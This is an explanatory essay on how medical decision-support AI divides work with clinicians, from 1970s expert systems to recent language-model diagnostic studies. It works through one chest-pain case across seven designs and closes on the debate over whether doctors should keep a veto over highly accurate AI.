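# Recommendation-centric and human-first designs for medical AI, and the role of clinician judgement

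## What separates the two kinds of design

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information or advice about a particular patient. In *Unremarkable AI*, Yang, Steinfeld and Zimmerman (2019) divide its work into diagnosis, treatment choice and prognosis (forecasting how a disease or treatment will turn out). Few people would call the most familiar examples AI, such as ECG machines that print their own reading of the heart's electrical activity, or hospital record systems that flag two drugs that interact harmfully. Newer systems learn patterns from large collections of scans or records. The most recent are language models, which let clinicians describe a case in ordinary prose.

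Most medical AI takes in patient data and produces a proposed diagnosis or action. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) call this kind of design recommendation-centric in *Beyond Recommendations*, a study of professional pilots choosing where to divert a flight. The system's main function is to produce a finished answer straight from the input data for the user to accept or reject. In a human-first design, the clinician forms and owns the judgement, and the AI informs, checks or criticises it. In *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025) call "decision support" a misnomer for most current tools, since a ready-made conclusion competes with the doctor's judgement and does little to support it.

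### One patient, two diagnoses

A hypothetical case illustrates the difference. A 58-year-old man has had chest pain and trouble breathing for three hours. He smokes, takes tablets for high blood pressure, and had a knee replacement three weeks ago. His pulse is 108, his oxygen level is low at 91 per cent, and his lungs sound clear. His heart tracing shows inverted T waves (one of the regular bumps in the trace is upside down) in the readings from the front of the chest. A first blood test shows slightly raised troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle.

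Two dangerous conditions fit this case. In a heart attack, a blocked coronary artery starves part of the heart muscle. In a pulmonary embolism, a clot, usually from a leg vein, lodges in the arteries of the lungs. The smoking and blood pressure suggest a heart attack, while the knee operation and the low oxygen with clear lungs suggest an embolism. The troponin and T waves don't distinguish between them, because a large clot in the lungs can also produce both by straining the right side of the heart. Both conditions call for blood-thinning drugs at first. After that, a heart-attack patient may go to a catheter laboratory, where a cardiologist opens the artery, while a suspected embolism needs a CT scan of the lung arteries.

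Suppose the patient has an embolism and the department's AI ranks heart attack first. The figures for its answer can come from a thought experiment in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (Holm, Stanton and Bartlett, 2021). A junior doctor in a busy emergency department consults a chest-pain system that she believes to be more accurate than the average cardiologist. It gives a probability of 76 per cent for condition A, 13 per cent for B and 11 per cent for everything else together, with the best treatment for each. She treats for A, and that diagnosis is wrong. For the patient here, A is the heart attack and B is the embolism.

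### Ways of relying on advice badly

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of searching for and weighing the evidence oneself. It leads to two kinds of error, which Holm and colleagues describe in terms that most of the literature shares. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, as when a doctor books the catheter laboratory because the system recommends it. An error of omission is failing to act because nothing prompted the action, as when she never orders the lung scan. Both can happen to the same patient. The omission is harder to find afterwards because the record doesn't show the order she should have made. According to the same paper, heavy workload, complex tasks, time pressure and trust in the system all make automation bias more likely, and precautions reduce it but don't reliably remove it.

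Over-reliance means accepting advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Tim Miller (2023) notes that researchers often attribute over-reliance to automation bias and under-reliance to "algorithmic aversion", the habit of rejecting advice from a machine that one would accept from a person. But over-reliance describes the result of a decision, not how the person reached it, as automation bias does. The doctor could examine the man, weigh every finding, conclude for herself that he was having a heart attack, and then accept the AI's matching answer. If that diagnosis was wrong, an experiment that counted only final answers would score her decision as over-reliance, although she took no shortcut.

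Appropriate reliance is accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Both halves have to be counted, because each is trivially easy alone: a doctor who accepts everything never under-relies, and a doctor who ignores the machine never over-relies. Some made-up numbers show what hangs on this. Say the AI is right in 85 of 100 cases and the doctor, unaided, in 75. If she accepts all its advice, the pair scores 85 and she has added nothing. To beat 85 she must rescue more of the AI's 15 wrong cases than she spoils of its 85 right ones:

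team score = AI's score + cases rescued − cases spoiled

If the clinician rescues 10 cases and spoils 6, the pair scores 89. If she rescues 10 and spoils 12, the pair scores 83, which is worse than the AI alone, even though she caught two-thirds of its mistakes. When clinician and AI together do better than either alone, the result is called complementarity, and Zhang and colleagues report that controlled studies often fail to find it. A design that only makes people warier of the AI raises both the number of cases rescued and the number spoiled, so it may not improve the score.

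Anchoring is staying too close to the first answer one has seen or given. Sokol and colleagues name it, along with premature closure (jumping to a conclusion before considering all the necessary evidence), as the most prevalent fault in how doctors put diagnostic information together. It can happen without AI, for example when a doctor reads a triage nurse's note that says "cardiac chest pain". Adding an AI gives the doctor a second possible anchor, and which one she stays close to depends partly on when she sees the AI's answer. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews two experiments on people under time pressure. When participants saw the AI's prediction at the start, those with less time stayed closer to it when it was wrong. When they answered first and saw the AI's recommendation afterwards, those with less time stayed closer to their own answer.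 The participants were not experts and the tasks were not medical, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to an emergency department. Still, the pattern suggests that changing the order may only shift the anchor from the AI's answer to the doctor's own, rather than remove anchoring.

### Answering first and having the last word

People may call a design human-first because of order, meaning the clinician gives an answer before seeing the AI's, or because of authority, meaning the clinician's judgement decides what happens to the patient. People often conflate the two, but a system can have either one without the other.

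A design can have the clinician answer first without giving her authority over the decision. For example, a doctor might enter "pulmonary embolism" before seeing the AI's diagnosis of "heart attack". But her department sends every patient the AI labels as a heart attack down the cardiac pathway, and changing that requires a consultant's signature, which is hard to get at three in the morning. Her diagnosis therefore has no effect on where the patient goes.

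Usually, the clinician has the final say but sees the AI's answer before forming her own judgement. The answer is already on the screen when she opens the record, and she can dismiss it with one click, without having to explain why.

Doctors can also have more or less authority to overrule a system, and formal rules often don't show how much. ONCOCIN, an early computer adviser on cancer treatment, let doctors depart from its plan but required them to justify their reasoning each time. According to Gertner (1994), in *Critiquing*, doctors disliked this enough that the developers rebuilt the interface. The junior doctor in the thought experiment is formally free to overrule the chest-pain system, but her department has told her to use it and to have confidence in it. Holm and colleagues suggest that overruling it may feel to her like overruling a senior colleague on the telephone. They also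 discuss European data-protection law, which restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing. The official guidance asks for a human who considers all the relevant data and has the "authority and competence to change the decision", a test that a doctor can meet even if she reads the AI's answer first.

How to handle disagreement between the clinician and the AI is also a question of authority. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma find three proposals in the ethical literature: determine when the clinician is justified in deferring to the AI, determine when the clinician should overrule it, or get a second human opinion. Any of these could apply whether the clinician or the AI answered first.

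The interface determines whether clinicians see the AI's recommendation before or after making their own judgement, and a programmer can change that order in an afternoon. Authority over the final decision depends on hospital rules, staffing, seniority and how many minutes a doctor has per patient. Experiments with written cases can easily vary the order but hardly vary authority, because the participant nearly always makes the final decision without being constrained by a consultant, queue or protocol.

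### The same patient under seven designs

A doctor and an AI can divide the work in many ways, and lists of them differ; the Shared CAIRE project, for example, uses six models. Seven designs cover most of the possibilities. In each, the man with chest pain, the doctor, and the AI's mistaken underlying estimate are the same.

With a *bare recommendation*, the doctor opens the record and reads one line: heart attack, start treatment, refer to cardiology. She can accept or decline it. To check it, she must reason backward, as Zhang and colleagues put it, from the conclusion to the findings that might have produced it, and the pain, the smoking and the troponin all fit. The single line also omits the 13 per cent chance of embolism that the AI computed. An embolism can kill within hours, and most doctors would scan for it at far lower odds. The version in the thought experiment does show all the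 probabilities, so a doctor who reads past the top of the list would have reason to order the scan.

An *explained recommendation* also gives the reasons for its answer. Beneath "heart attack" the screen lists the findings that most influenced it: chest pain, raised troponin, inverted T waves and smoking. Another style of explanation is counterfactual and shows how the answer would change if, for example, the troponin had been normal. The doctor is supposed to read the reasons, spot a weak one and adjust her trust. Here all the findings are true, but two of them fit an embolism equally well, and a list of reasons for heart attack doesn't show that. Tim Miller objects more generally that the usual explanation offers evidence for the machine's choice and against the alternatives, and so works as persuasion. The doctor also has to explain the machine's output as well as the man's symptoms. It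 is unsettled whether explanations help people catch errors. Mastrianni and colleagues cite studies in which over-reliance fell and others in which it rose.

In the *commit-then-reveal* design, the doctor sees the history and test results but no AI output until she has entered an answer. She writes "pulmonary embolism, order CT". The software then shows "heart attack, 76 per cent", and she keeps her answer or changes it. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, meaning an interface step that makes the user think before accepting advice; enforced waiting times are another example. The AI gives her the same output as the bare or explained recommendation would, only later. The design is therefore clinician-first in order but still recommendation-centric in content, which is one reason to use the label "human-first" carefully. Two drawbacks recur in the literature that Mastrianni and colleagues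 and Zhang and colleagues survey. Users find the systems less useful, and the forcing can lower acceptance of the AI's advice whether the advice is right or wrong. The doctor also gets no help when she is thinking hardest. If her first answer had been "heart attack", the AI's output would have matched it, and the forcing step would have achieved nothing for this patient.

*Evidence without a verdict* drops the recommendation. Tim Miller calls his version "evaluative AI" and introduces it through two imaginary friends. Bluster always announces the right decision and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and lays out the evidence for and against each option you raise, but never gives an answer. In the emergency department, the doctor names the two conditions on her mind or asks the software for a short list. For embolism, the screen lists the recent knee operation, the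 fast pulse and the low oxygen with clear lungs as evidence in favour, and the lack of leg swelling as evidence against. For heart attack, it lists the smoking and the blood pressure in favour, and the low oxygen with clear lungs against, because a heart attack does not easily explain it. The troponin and the T waves appear under both. This evidence gives her a good reason to scan, but she has to find that reason herself. Some versions also give each finding a number, called a weight of evidence, for how far it shifts the odds.

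The reasoning behind this comes from an account of abductive reasoning, the philosophers' term for how people explain surprising facts. They notice something odd, think of possible causes, look for evidence that bears on each, settle on one and reconsider if new facts arrive. A recommendation comes at the end of that sequence, whereas evidence for and against comes in the middle, while the person is still comparing possibilities. Offering evidence also lets the user choose which possibilities to discuss, a form of control distinct from order and authority. Tim Miller reports that when he asked an audience of more than a hundred people at a talk to choose between the two friends, three chose Bluster, the one who gives recommendations. Preferences expressed at a talk are poor evidence of what would help a tired doctor, and Miller himself limits the proposal to infrequent decisions that have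 medium or high stakes and leave time to explore. A list of evidence can also imply a verdict, because somebody has to decide which findings to include, and six items against two looks like an answer.

Milder versions of this design are sometimes grouped as information-only support. Zhang and colleagues describe a pathology tool that shows the specialist which parts of a slide may contain tumour, but not how the model classified them. Its makers tuned it to miss as little as possible, so a pathologist who finds nothing in the suggested regions can be fairly sure about the rest. Researchers redesigned a sepsis alarm to propose the laboratory tests that would most reduce uncertainty. For the man with chest pain, such a tool would suggest the CT scan. This leaves the diagnosis open but is still a proposed action of a sort, so the category has no sharp boundary.

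A *silent checker* shows nothing until the clinician's plan looks wrong. The doctor orders aspirin, a second troponin and a cardiology review, and no message appears. A few minutes later, with no lung scan ordered, a message suggests considering pulmonary embolism because of the patient's recent surgery and low oxygen. This message appears only if the software gives enough weight to a 13 per cent risk. A checker that compared only top diagnoses would show nothing, because the doctor and the AI agree on the most likely one. AI Consult, which clinicians at Penda Health in Kenya have used with real patients, is a current example of a silent checker.

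Deciding when to interrupt is the hard part, and the fullest account of how to do it is thirty years old. Gertner, Webber and Clarke, in *Upholding the Maxim of Relevance during Patient-Centered Activities*, describe TraumaTIQ, a program for doctors treating gunshot and stab wounds. It worked in steps:

1. A nurse entered findings and the doctor's orders into an electronic chart as they happened.
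2. A companion program, TraumAID, worked out its own plan for the patient and kept it off the doctor's screen.
3. TraumaTIQ inferred the purpose of each order. If the order matched TraumAID's plan, it assumed the same purpose, which the designers called giving the physician the "benefit of the doubt".
4. It compared the two plans for four kinds of mismatch: something left undone, something done without good reason, a poor choice of procedure, or a bad sequence.
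5. It graded each mismatch as tolerable, potentially harmful or potentially fatal, and passed over the tolerable ones.

The program flagged unnecessary abdominal surgery but not an unnecessary chest X-ray. It issued a reminder about an undone task after about a tenth of the time the task could safely wait, so roughly six minutes for a task that could wait an hour. The designers admitted that the grading was rough, based on cost and whether a procedure was invasive. With any checker of this kind, the absence of a warning can mean that the plan is sound or that nobody entered a procedure, such as a knee operation, and no grading can fix this. A doctor who comes to read the absence of a warning as approval may make new errors of omission as a result.

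Yang and colleagues tried something similar for a slower decision, whether to implant a mechanical heart pump. Their software prepared the slides for the team's weekly meeting and put a small survival forecast in the top corner. They intended the team to be able to ignore the forecast when it matched what everyone thought, and the whole room to see any mismatch, so that a junior member could point at the chart instead of contradicting a surgeon. However, no hospital would let the researchers show the slides for a patient whose case was still being decided.

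With *two independent opinions*, the doctor and the AI each work up the case without seeing the other's answer, and the two opinions are then compared in writing. Suppose the doctor diagnoses an embolism and the AI a heart attack. The comparison lists what they agree on (a raised troponin, a strained heart, the need for monitoring) and where they differ, and notes that a CT scan would settle the question. The doctor reads it and decides. As in commit-then-reveal, she gives her opinion before seeing the AI's, but here the AI doesn't see hers either, which guards against it leaning towards whatever the user has just told it. She also receives an explanation of the disagreement, whereas commit-then-reveal would give her a competing diagnosis. The drawback is that she must spend time writing a full opinion for every patient, including the many on whom she and the AI would have agreed anyway.

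In the last design, *AI consultation with sign-off*, the software questions the patient, writes the history, proposes a diagnosis and plan, and sends the file to a clinician for approval. The idea is decades old. In a paper submitted in 1986, Schmidt, Pearl and colleagues described a program that interviewed lung patients directly in a Salt Lake City hospital and listed one to five possible diagnoses from their answers alone. In the case of the 58-year-old man, the doctor who signs the file can catch the mistake if the software asked about recent operations. If it did not, she sees a tidy account of a smoker with chest pain and no sign that anything is missing. Although she has full authority, she reviews the case last and has only the evidence that the AI collected.

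In all seven designs the clinician nominally decides. What differs is who answers first, and what might hollow the decision out.

| Design | Who answers first | What can weaken the clinician's authority |
|---|---|---|
| Bare recommendation | AI | A rule or habit of following the screen |
| Explained recommendation | AI | Reasons that give one side only |
| Commit-then-reveal | Clinician | Having to justify any disagreement |
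| Evidence without a verdict | Clinician; the AI gives no answer | The choice of which findings to list |
| Silent checker | Clinician | Reading silence as approval |
| Two independent opinions | Both, unseen by each other | The wording of the comparison |
| AI consultation with sign-off | AI | Evidence that arrives only through the AI |

Real systems mix the two kinds of design. Mastrianni and colleagues built a display for trauma teams that gathered patient information as a case unfolded and, in one version, added a recommendation at the end. Many participants had already made up their minds by then, so the recommendation often worked as a cognitive forcing step that checked their decision. The same text would have been an ordinary recommendation if it had appeared at the start of the case.

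### The dispute before machine learning

This disagreement predates neural networks. The medical AI of the 1970s consisted of expert systems, programs that applied written medical knowledge to the facts of a case. Many ran on explicit rules, and Holm and colleagues give a typical one: if the patient has a temperature of 38.5 °C or more and coughs up green sputum, order a chest X-ray. The best known was MYCIN, built at Stanford, which diagnosed infections of the blood and brain and recommended treatment. Robertson (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and expert systems their application to military medicine*, describes it as nearly as accurate as human physicians.

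INTERNIST-1, from the University of Pittsburgh, was more ambitious and aimed to cover all of general internal medicine. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes a store of more than 500 disease profiles, which took 15 person-years to build. The program listed every disease that could explain any of the patient's findings and scored each one. A disease gained 20 points for each of the patient's findings of which it was the most common cause, and lost 30 for each finding that it essentially always produces but the patient lacked. It also lost between 2 and 40 points for each finding it could not explain, depending on the finding's importance. The program then sorted the list, set aside the low-scoring diseases and identified the rivals of the leading disease. Two diseases counted as rivals if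 together they explained no more of the findings than one of them did alone. The program then asked further questions until it could reach a conclusion. On 19 hard published cases, it did about as well as the hospital's own clinicians and worse than the experts who had discussed the cases in print. Its developers judged it not yet reliable enough for use on patients.

These programs were recommendation-centric, and they drew objections early. In 1983 Perry Miller (unrelated to Tim Miller or to INTERNIST-1's Randolph Miller) presented ATTENDING, a program for anaesthetists, in *Medical Plan-Analysis*. The anaesthetist entered an anaesthetic plan for a patient. ATTENDING assessed the risks of each choice, suggested alternatives where it found them, confirmed the acceptable choices, and printed the result as a few paragraphs of prose. It was in experimental use for teaching trainees. Perry Miller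 argued that the usual kind of system, which simulates a doctor's decision, in effect tells the doctor how to practise medicine. Another paper on the program, *ATTENDING*, claimed only that critiquing "may prove more acceptable clinically", which was appropriately cautious because the idea was untested.

Gertner argues that anaesthetists differ in training and habit, and that often no single plan is correct, so a program that prints one answer will often be printing someone else's preference. He also warns that a doctor told what is "right" may take the advice too literally, without evaluating it, or may tire of being contradicted and stop using the program. These concerns about over-reliance and under-reliance sound current, although he was describing software that had not learned from data.

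Later programs in the same family came even closer to the present alternatives. With ICON, a radiologist entered the findings from a chest X-ray and proposed a diagnosis. The program then described how well the findings fitted the diagnosis and what further findings would clarify it, a method similar to that of Tim Miller's Prudence. The rebuilt version of ONCOCIN came close to providing two independent opinions with a written comparison. It worked out its own cancer treatment plan, withheld it, asked for the doctor's, and then listed the significant differences. The doctor could select any item to see the rule behind it in plain English.

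TraumAID is evidence that designers chose critiquing for reasons other than having programs too weak to give orders. Gertner reports that expert judges compared its plans with the care that 97 injured patients had received, and rated the actual care unacceptable in 14 cases and the program's plan unacceptable in 4. The comparison may favor the software, because a plan on paper has advantages over care delivered at night to a bleeding patient. But the designers believed that their program planned better than doctors did, and they still chose to hide the plan. An early pilot study had shown that doctors disliked having the whole plan constantly displayed. Gertner and colleagues explain that much of the time it matched what the doctors were already going to do, and that a full plan made it hard to see which part, if any, deserved attention.

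The best-known attack came from inside the INTERNIST-1 project. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, Miller and Masarie (1990) argued that early developers' over-ambitious model of diagnostic help had contributed to the poor acceptance of their programs. In this model, the doctor brings a case to the machine, answers its questions and otherwise defers to it. A year later, in *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine*, Shortliffe set out the two charges against the model, that it wasted the physician's special skill in observing patients and that it gave the user too little control over how to apply the program's knowledge. He thought both were correct, which was a concession because MYCIN was his own project.

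Randolph Miller (2010) reports in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* that a full INTERNIST-1 consultation took 60 to 90 minutes of the doctor's time. The team also came to see that few clinicians lose all their diagnostic ability when they meet a hard case, so most did not need a program to take over the entire diagnosis. Its successor, Quick Medical Reference, kept the store of knowledge but changed what a doctor could do with it. It answered small questions in seconds, such as which findings best confirm a suspicion of lupus. It could also critique a doctor's proposed diagnosis by listing the findings that the diagnosis explained, the expected findings that were absent, and the unchecked findings that would be good to check next. For the man with chest pain, a doctor who entered "pulmonary embolism" would have had something close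 to the evidence-without-a-verdict screen on a 1980s desktop computer. The package still included a full INTERNIST-style consultation as one tool among several.

The evidence behind these redesigns was thin by present standards. ONCOCIN's redesign was based on user complaints, TraumAID's on an early pilot study, and QMR's on its developers' experience of what doctors would tolerate. Most of this evidence was about whether doctors would use a program, and very little was about whether patients did better.

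Machine learning made recommendations harder to explain, but it also made them the easiest kind of support to build. A doctor who doubted ONCOCIN's advice could read the rule behind it and judge whether it was medically sound. The calculations inside a neural network can be inspected in principle, but Holm and colleagues point out that they are too complex, and rely on features too far removed from ordinary language, for anyone to read them as reasons. Explaining recommendations therefore became a research field of its own. Given enough labelled cases, an engineer can train a model to go straight from data to diagnosis, while a useful critiquing system needs some representation of the doctor's plan and purpose. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this convenience, more than any study of what decision-makers need, explains why so much recent research has passed over the older alternatives.

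## The arguments for recommending and for leaving the judgement to the clinician

Recommendations are easy to build, but there is also a serious argument for them that predates medical AI. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of using facts about a person to make a forecast. In clinical prediction, an expert weighs the facts in their head. In statistical prediction, a fixed formula combines them, so the same facts always give the same answer. Meehl gathered about twenty studies that had tried both, on questions such as who would recover from a psychiatric illness or break parole. In nearly all of them, the formula matched or beat the expert.

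In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), Grove and colleagues repeated the comparison between formulas and clinicians with 136 studies. The formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. They were clearly more accurate in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the clinicians were in 6 to 16 per cent. The clinicians' experience made little difference. One likely reason the formulas did better is that they always give each fact the same weight, which a tired expert doesn't do.

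These studies compare a formula with an expert. Few of them cover the situation a recommendation creates, in which the expert sees the formula's answer and may overrule it. Taken strictly, Meehl's result is a reason to follow the formula, and it leaves no obvious job for the person who can overrule it. Most designers of decision support have not drawn that conclusion.

### Speed and scarce expertise

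A doctor can read "heart attack, refer to cardiology" in two seconds, while reading the evidence for and against three diagnoses takes longer. Tim Miller, who wants doctors to have the evidence, concedes that his design is unlikely to reduce mental effort. But a doctor who checks a recommendation properly has to do much of the same work. A recommendation therefore saves time mainly when she doesn't check it, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right.

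Recommendations may also be more useful to clinicians with less expertise, because a list of findings helps only those who know what the findings mean. A nurse alone in a rural clinic may not know that low oxygen with clear lungs suggests a clot, but she can act on "send for a lung scan". Without a machine's opinion, many patients would get no specialist opinion at all. According to Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica*, Dominic King, who runs Microsoft's work on health AI, says the biggest problem in health care is the widening gap between the demand for medical expertise and its supply.

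An inexperienced nurse stands to benefit most from a good system's advice, but is also most likely to be harmed by a bad system because inexperience makes its errors hard to spot. In the research that Tim Miller reviews, experts shown only a recommendation fell back on their own knowledge, while novices relied on the tool too much.

### Microsoft's panel of simulated doctors

Both arguments get stronger as AI becomes more accurate. Some of the most striking recent figures come from the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) describe an early version in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, along with the test they built for it from 304 difficult *New England Journal of Medicine* cases.

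The solver, human or machine, starts with two or three sentences about a patient. It can then ask questions, order specific tests, or commit to one final diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper holds the full case file and releases only what the solver asks for. If the file has no result for a test, the Gatekeeper invents one that fits the case, because solvers in pilot runs had inferred from the reply "Not Available" that they were on the wrong track. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies flagged eight as potentially problematic and found none that revealed the diagnosis. A second model, the Judge, grades the final answer from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 or more counts as correct, meaning that a doctor working from that answer would treat the patient in largely the same way as one working from the true diagnosis.

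MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that has one language model work through five roles. The first keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diseases, and the second picks the tests that would best separate them. The third argues against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could refute it. The fourth vetoes low-value tests, and the fifth checks the output for consistency. The third role resembles the critic that human-first designers want to give the doctor, but it challenges the model's own diagnosis.

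The later results appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026. MAI-DxO scored 83.2 per cent on the journal cases and generalist physicians scored 36.1 per cent, according to the paper's summary, quoted in *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026). On 325 more typical cases, from patients admitted through an emergency department, the scores were 80.3 and 46.8 per cent respectively. The doctors could consult reference materials; without them, doctors scored 22 per cent on the journal cases. The tests MAI-DxO ordered would have cost between a third and a half as much as the doctors' tests, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*.

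Most of this skill comes from the underlying model rather than the panel, so a hospital could get most of the benefit from a general-purpose model. Punto Informatico reports that GPT-5 with a short, plain prompt got 78.9 per cent of the journal cases right, and that the panel added about four points and cut the estimated cost per case by about $3,000, from about $8,400. The panel helped GPT-5.5 more on those cases, raising its score from 72 to almost 87 per cent, but on the emergency cases GPT-5.5 scored about 85 per cent with or without the panel.

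One weakness of the comparison is that the study tested the AI against generalists working alone, whereas cases like the journal's normally go to specialists or whole teams. The rise from 22 to 36 per cent also shows how much a doctor's score depends on the resources she has. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* reports that when clinicians reviewed 71 of the emergency records, they corrected the reference diagnosis in 13. If the unreviewed records contain errors at a similar rate, the scoring marked some correct answers wrong for both doctors and the AI. The emergency records also exclude patients who went straight to intensive care.

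Still, none of this eliminates the 47-point gap for a generalist working alone. Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026) covers another study in which a language model outperformed physicians, on tasks that included real emergency-room data. Microsoft has not yet shown that real patients do better with its system. It plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. According to Inc. Russia, consenting patients will receive ordinary care while researchers compare the system's recommendations with the doctors' decisions.

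### The case for AI deciding alone

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians* (*JAMA*, August 2026), Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla question whether doctors should be able to overrule an AI that is much better than they are. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they claim that language models already surpass physicians at taking histories, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing at least some chronic diseases. They also cite research on human-AI teams showing that once the AI is consistently better than the person, letting the person correct it tends to make the result worse. On this argument, a doctor who checks the AI's work would be a source of harm. They predict that autonomous AI could be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030.

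The claim that doctors would make things worse rests on two arguments. The first is algorithmic aversion, which appears in roughly three-quarters of the studies on the subject, is strongest among experts and persists even after people learn that the algorithm is more accurate. The second is that doctors who rely on AI may lose the skill they need to supervise it, a loss that researchers have already reported among endoscopists.

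Some of the evidence is impressive. OpenAI's o3 model ranked the right diagnosis first in 60 per cent of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9 per cent of a 302-case subset. In a 2023 randomised trial, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (epocrates, 2026) highlights a comparison in which GPT-4 alone scored a median of 92 per cent on diagnostic reasoning and physicians using it scored 76 per cent.

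Emanuel and Baker-Butler also rely on Zeltzer's study of 461 visits by real patients, which they describe in a reply that Wachter published on his own site in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026). An AI questioned each patient online and recommended treatment. A physician with access to that recommendation then saw the patient and made their own. The physicians' recommendations were rated worse than the AI's. The study is closer to practice than any written case, but the physicians may not have read the AI's recommendations, and the ratings may not reflect how the patients fared. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* points out that the tool was a commercial product from K Health.

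epocrates notes that the essay dismisses a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT. Yet the essay accepts favourable results from GPT-4, which is also an old model. This is partly reasonable, since newer models can probably match an older model's win, while a draw by an older model is weak evidence about how newer ones would do. The reasoning is less convincing for doctors working with AI, because how well they use a model depends on the doctors, the interface and the task. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* covers a later trial in which doctors with a chatbot did as well as the chatbot alone on management decisions. The essay itself makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. Two of its four authors also have a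 financial interest in the subject. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, which sells AI-based care, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI.

Ranji raises a more basic objection in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. Most of the evidence concerns steps in care, such as reaching a diagnosis or following a guideline, and decades of work on hospital quality have shown that improving these steps doesn't always make patients healthier. He cites a Kenyan trial in which AI support improved the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans but left the rate of treatment failure unchanged. This is a good reason to demand trials that measure patients' health, but it doesn't favour relying on the doctor's judgement, since the same doubt applies to every study in which a doctor's diagnosis scored well.

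One can also accept the essay's evidence but reject its conclusion. Giving a doctor the AI's verdict and letting the doctor disregard it is only one way to design a human-AI team. If such teams lose some of the AI's accuracy, the fault may lie with the doctor, as Emanuel and colleagues think, or with the design.

### The case for leaving the judgement with the clinician

Tim Miller blames the recommendation-centric design. A doctor who is given a recommendation has to explain the machine's output as well as the symptoms, and Miller argues that the two need different hypotheses: diseases for the symptoms, and guesses about the software for the output. Explaining the recommendation to her helps her account for the output, so it keeps her reasoning backwards from a conclusion.

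Miller also cites Jenny Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists working on a problem. Those who fixed on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best reached an early conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. If that holds more widely, a useful tool would let the doctor form a hunch and then present evidence against it. Miller therefore defends intuition against designers who want to slow doctors down, citing a study of gastroenterology cases in which intuitive diagnosis beat step-by-step reasoning.

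Miller himself raises the best objection, that people often ignore recommendations and explanations and so may ignore evidence too. He answers that evidence fits the way people already reason and lets them control what they examine. This is a plausible prediction about behaviour, but his paper doesn't test it. His argument also concerns the quality of the doctor's reasoning, and a patient may care more about whether the answer is right. If the software is right 90 times in 100 and the doctor 75, a design that improves her reasoning enough to reach 80 still serves the patient worse than the software would.

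#### Facts the system lacks

Meehl himself gave the standard example of when a person should ignore a formula. The formula predicts that a professor will almost surely go to the cinema tonight, but you know that he has just broken his leg. Clinicians often have similar knowledge, such as that a patient can't afford the drug or looks far sicker than the numbers suggest. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) cite experience and expertise that the AI doesn't have access to as a key reason why people keep the power to decide.

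Defenders of formulas answer that experts find exceptions too often, and that their overrides, though each feels justified, do more harm than good on average. Software that includes a question about recent surgery will also record the knee operation of the man with chest pain, which a hurried doctor may miss.

Commentators disagree about whether patients will tell the AI what matters. Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, points to an Oxford study in which AI was much worse at diagnosis when laypeople supplied the facts than when it was given a prepared case. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that those laypeople were describing somebody else's symptoms. One of them reported "the worst headache of their life" as a "bad headache", which someone who actually had that headache would be unlikely to do. This is a fair criticism of the study, but it doesn't answer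 Wachter's worry that patients don't know which facts are important. The man with chest pain may not think his knee is worth mentioning, so the software would have to ask about it.

#### Values, responsibility and skill

Two patients may have the same small thyroid nodule and the same chance of cancer, but one wants a biopsy this week and the other, who is 84 and frail, would rather leave it alone. A program that recommends a biopsy to both relies on an unstated judgement about how much risk justifies the trouble of a biopsy. This is a real argument against recommending actions, but a weaker one against recommending diagnoses, because what the patient wants has no bearing on what the nodule is. It also favours evidence-based tools less than their advocates might hope. Tim Miller grades five kinds of decision support on whether they help people work out what matters to those affected, and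 all five fail, including his own. The relevant values are the patient's, and a patient can give them to a program as easily as to a doctor.

Wachter thinks doctors bring more than this to the encounter. TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina* explains his analogy: automatic doors should have made doormen unnecessary, but doormen also take in parcels and listen to complaints, and expensive buildings still employ them. A doctor likewise breaks bad news and guides a frightened patient towards a choice. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that keeping a doorman kills nobody, while doctors misdiagnose about 12 million cases a year. Their reply assumes that a doctor who stays must keep a veto over the diagnosis, but she could do everything Wachter describes without one.

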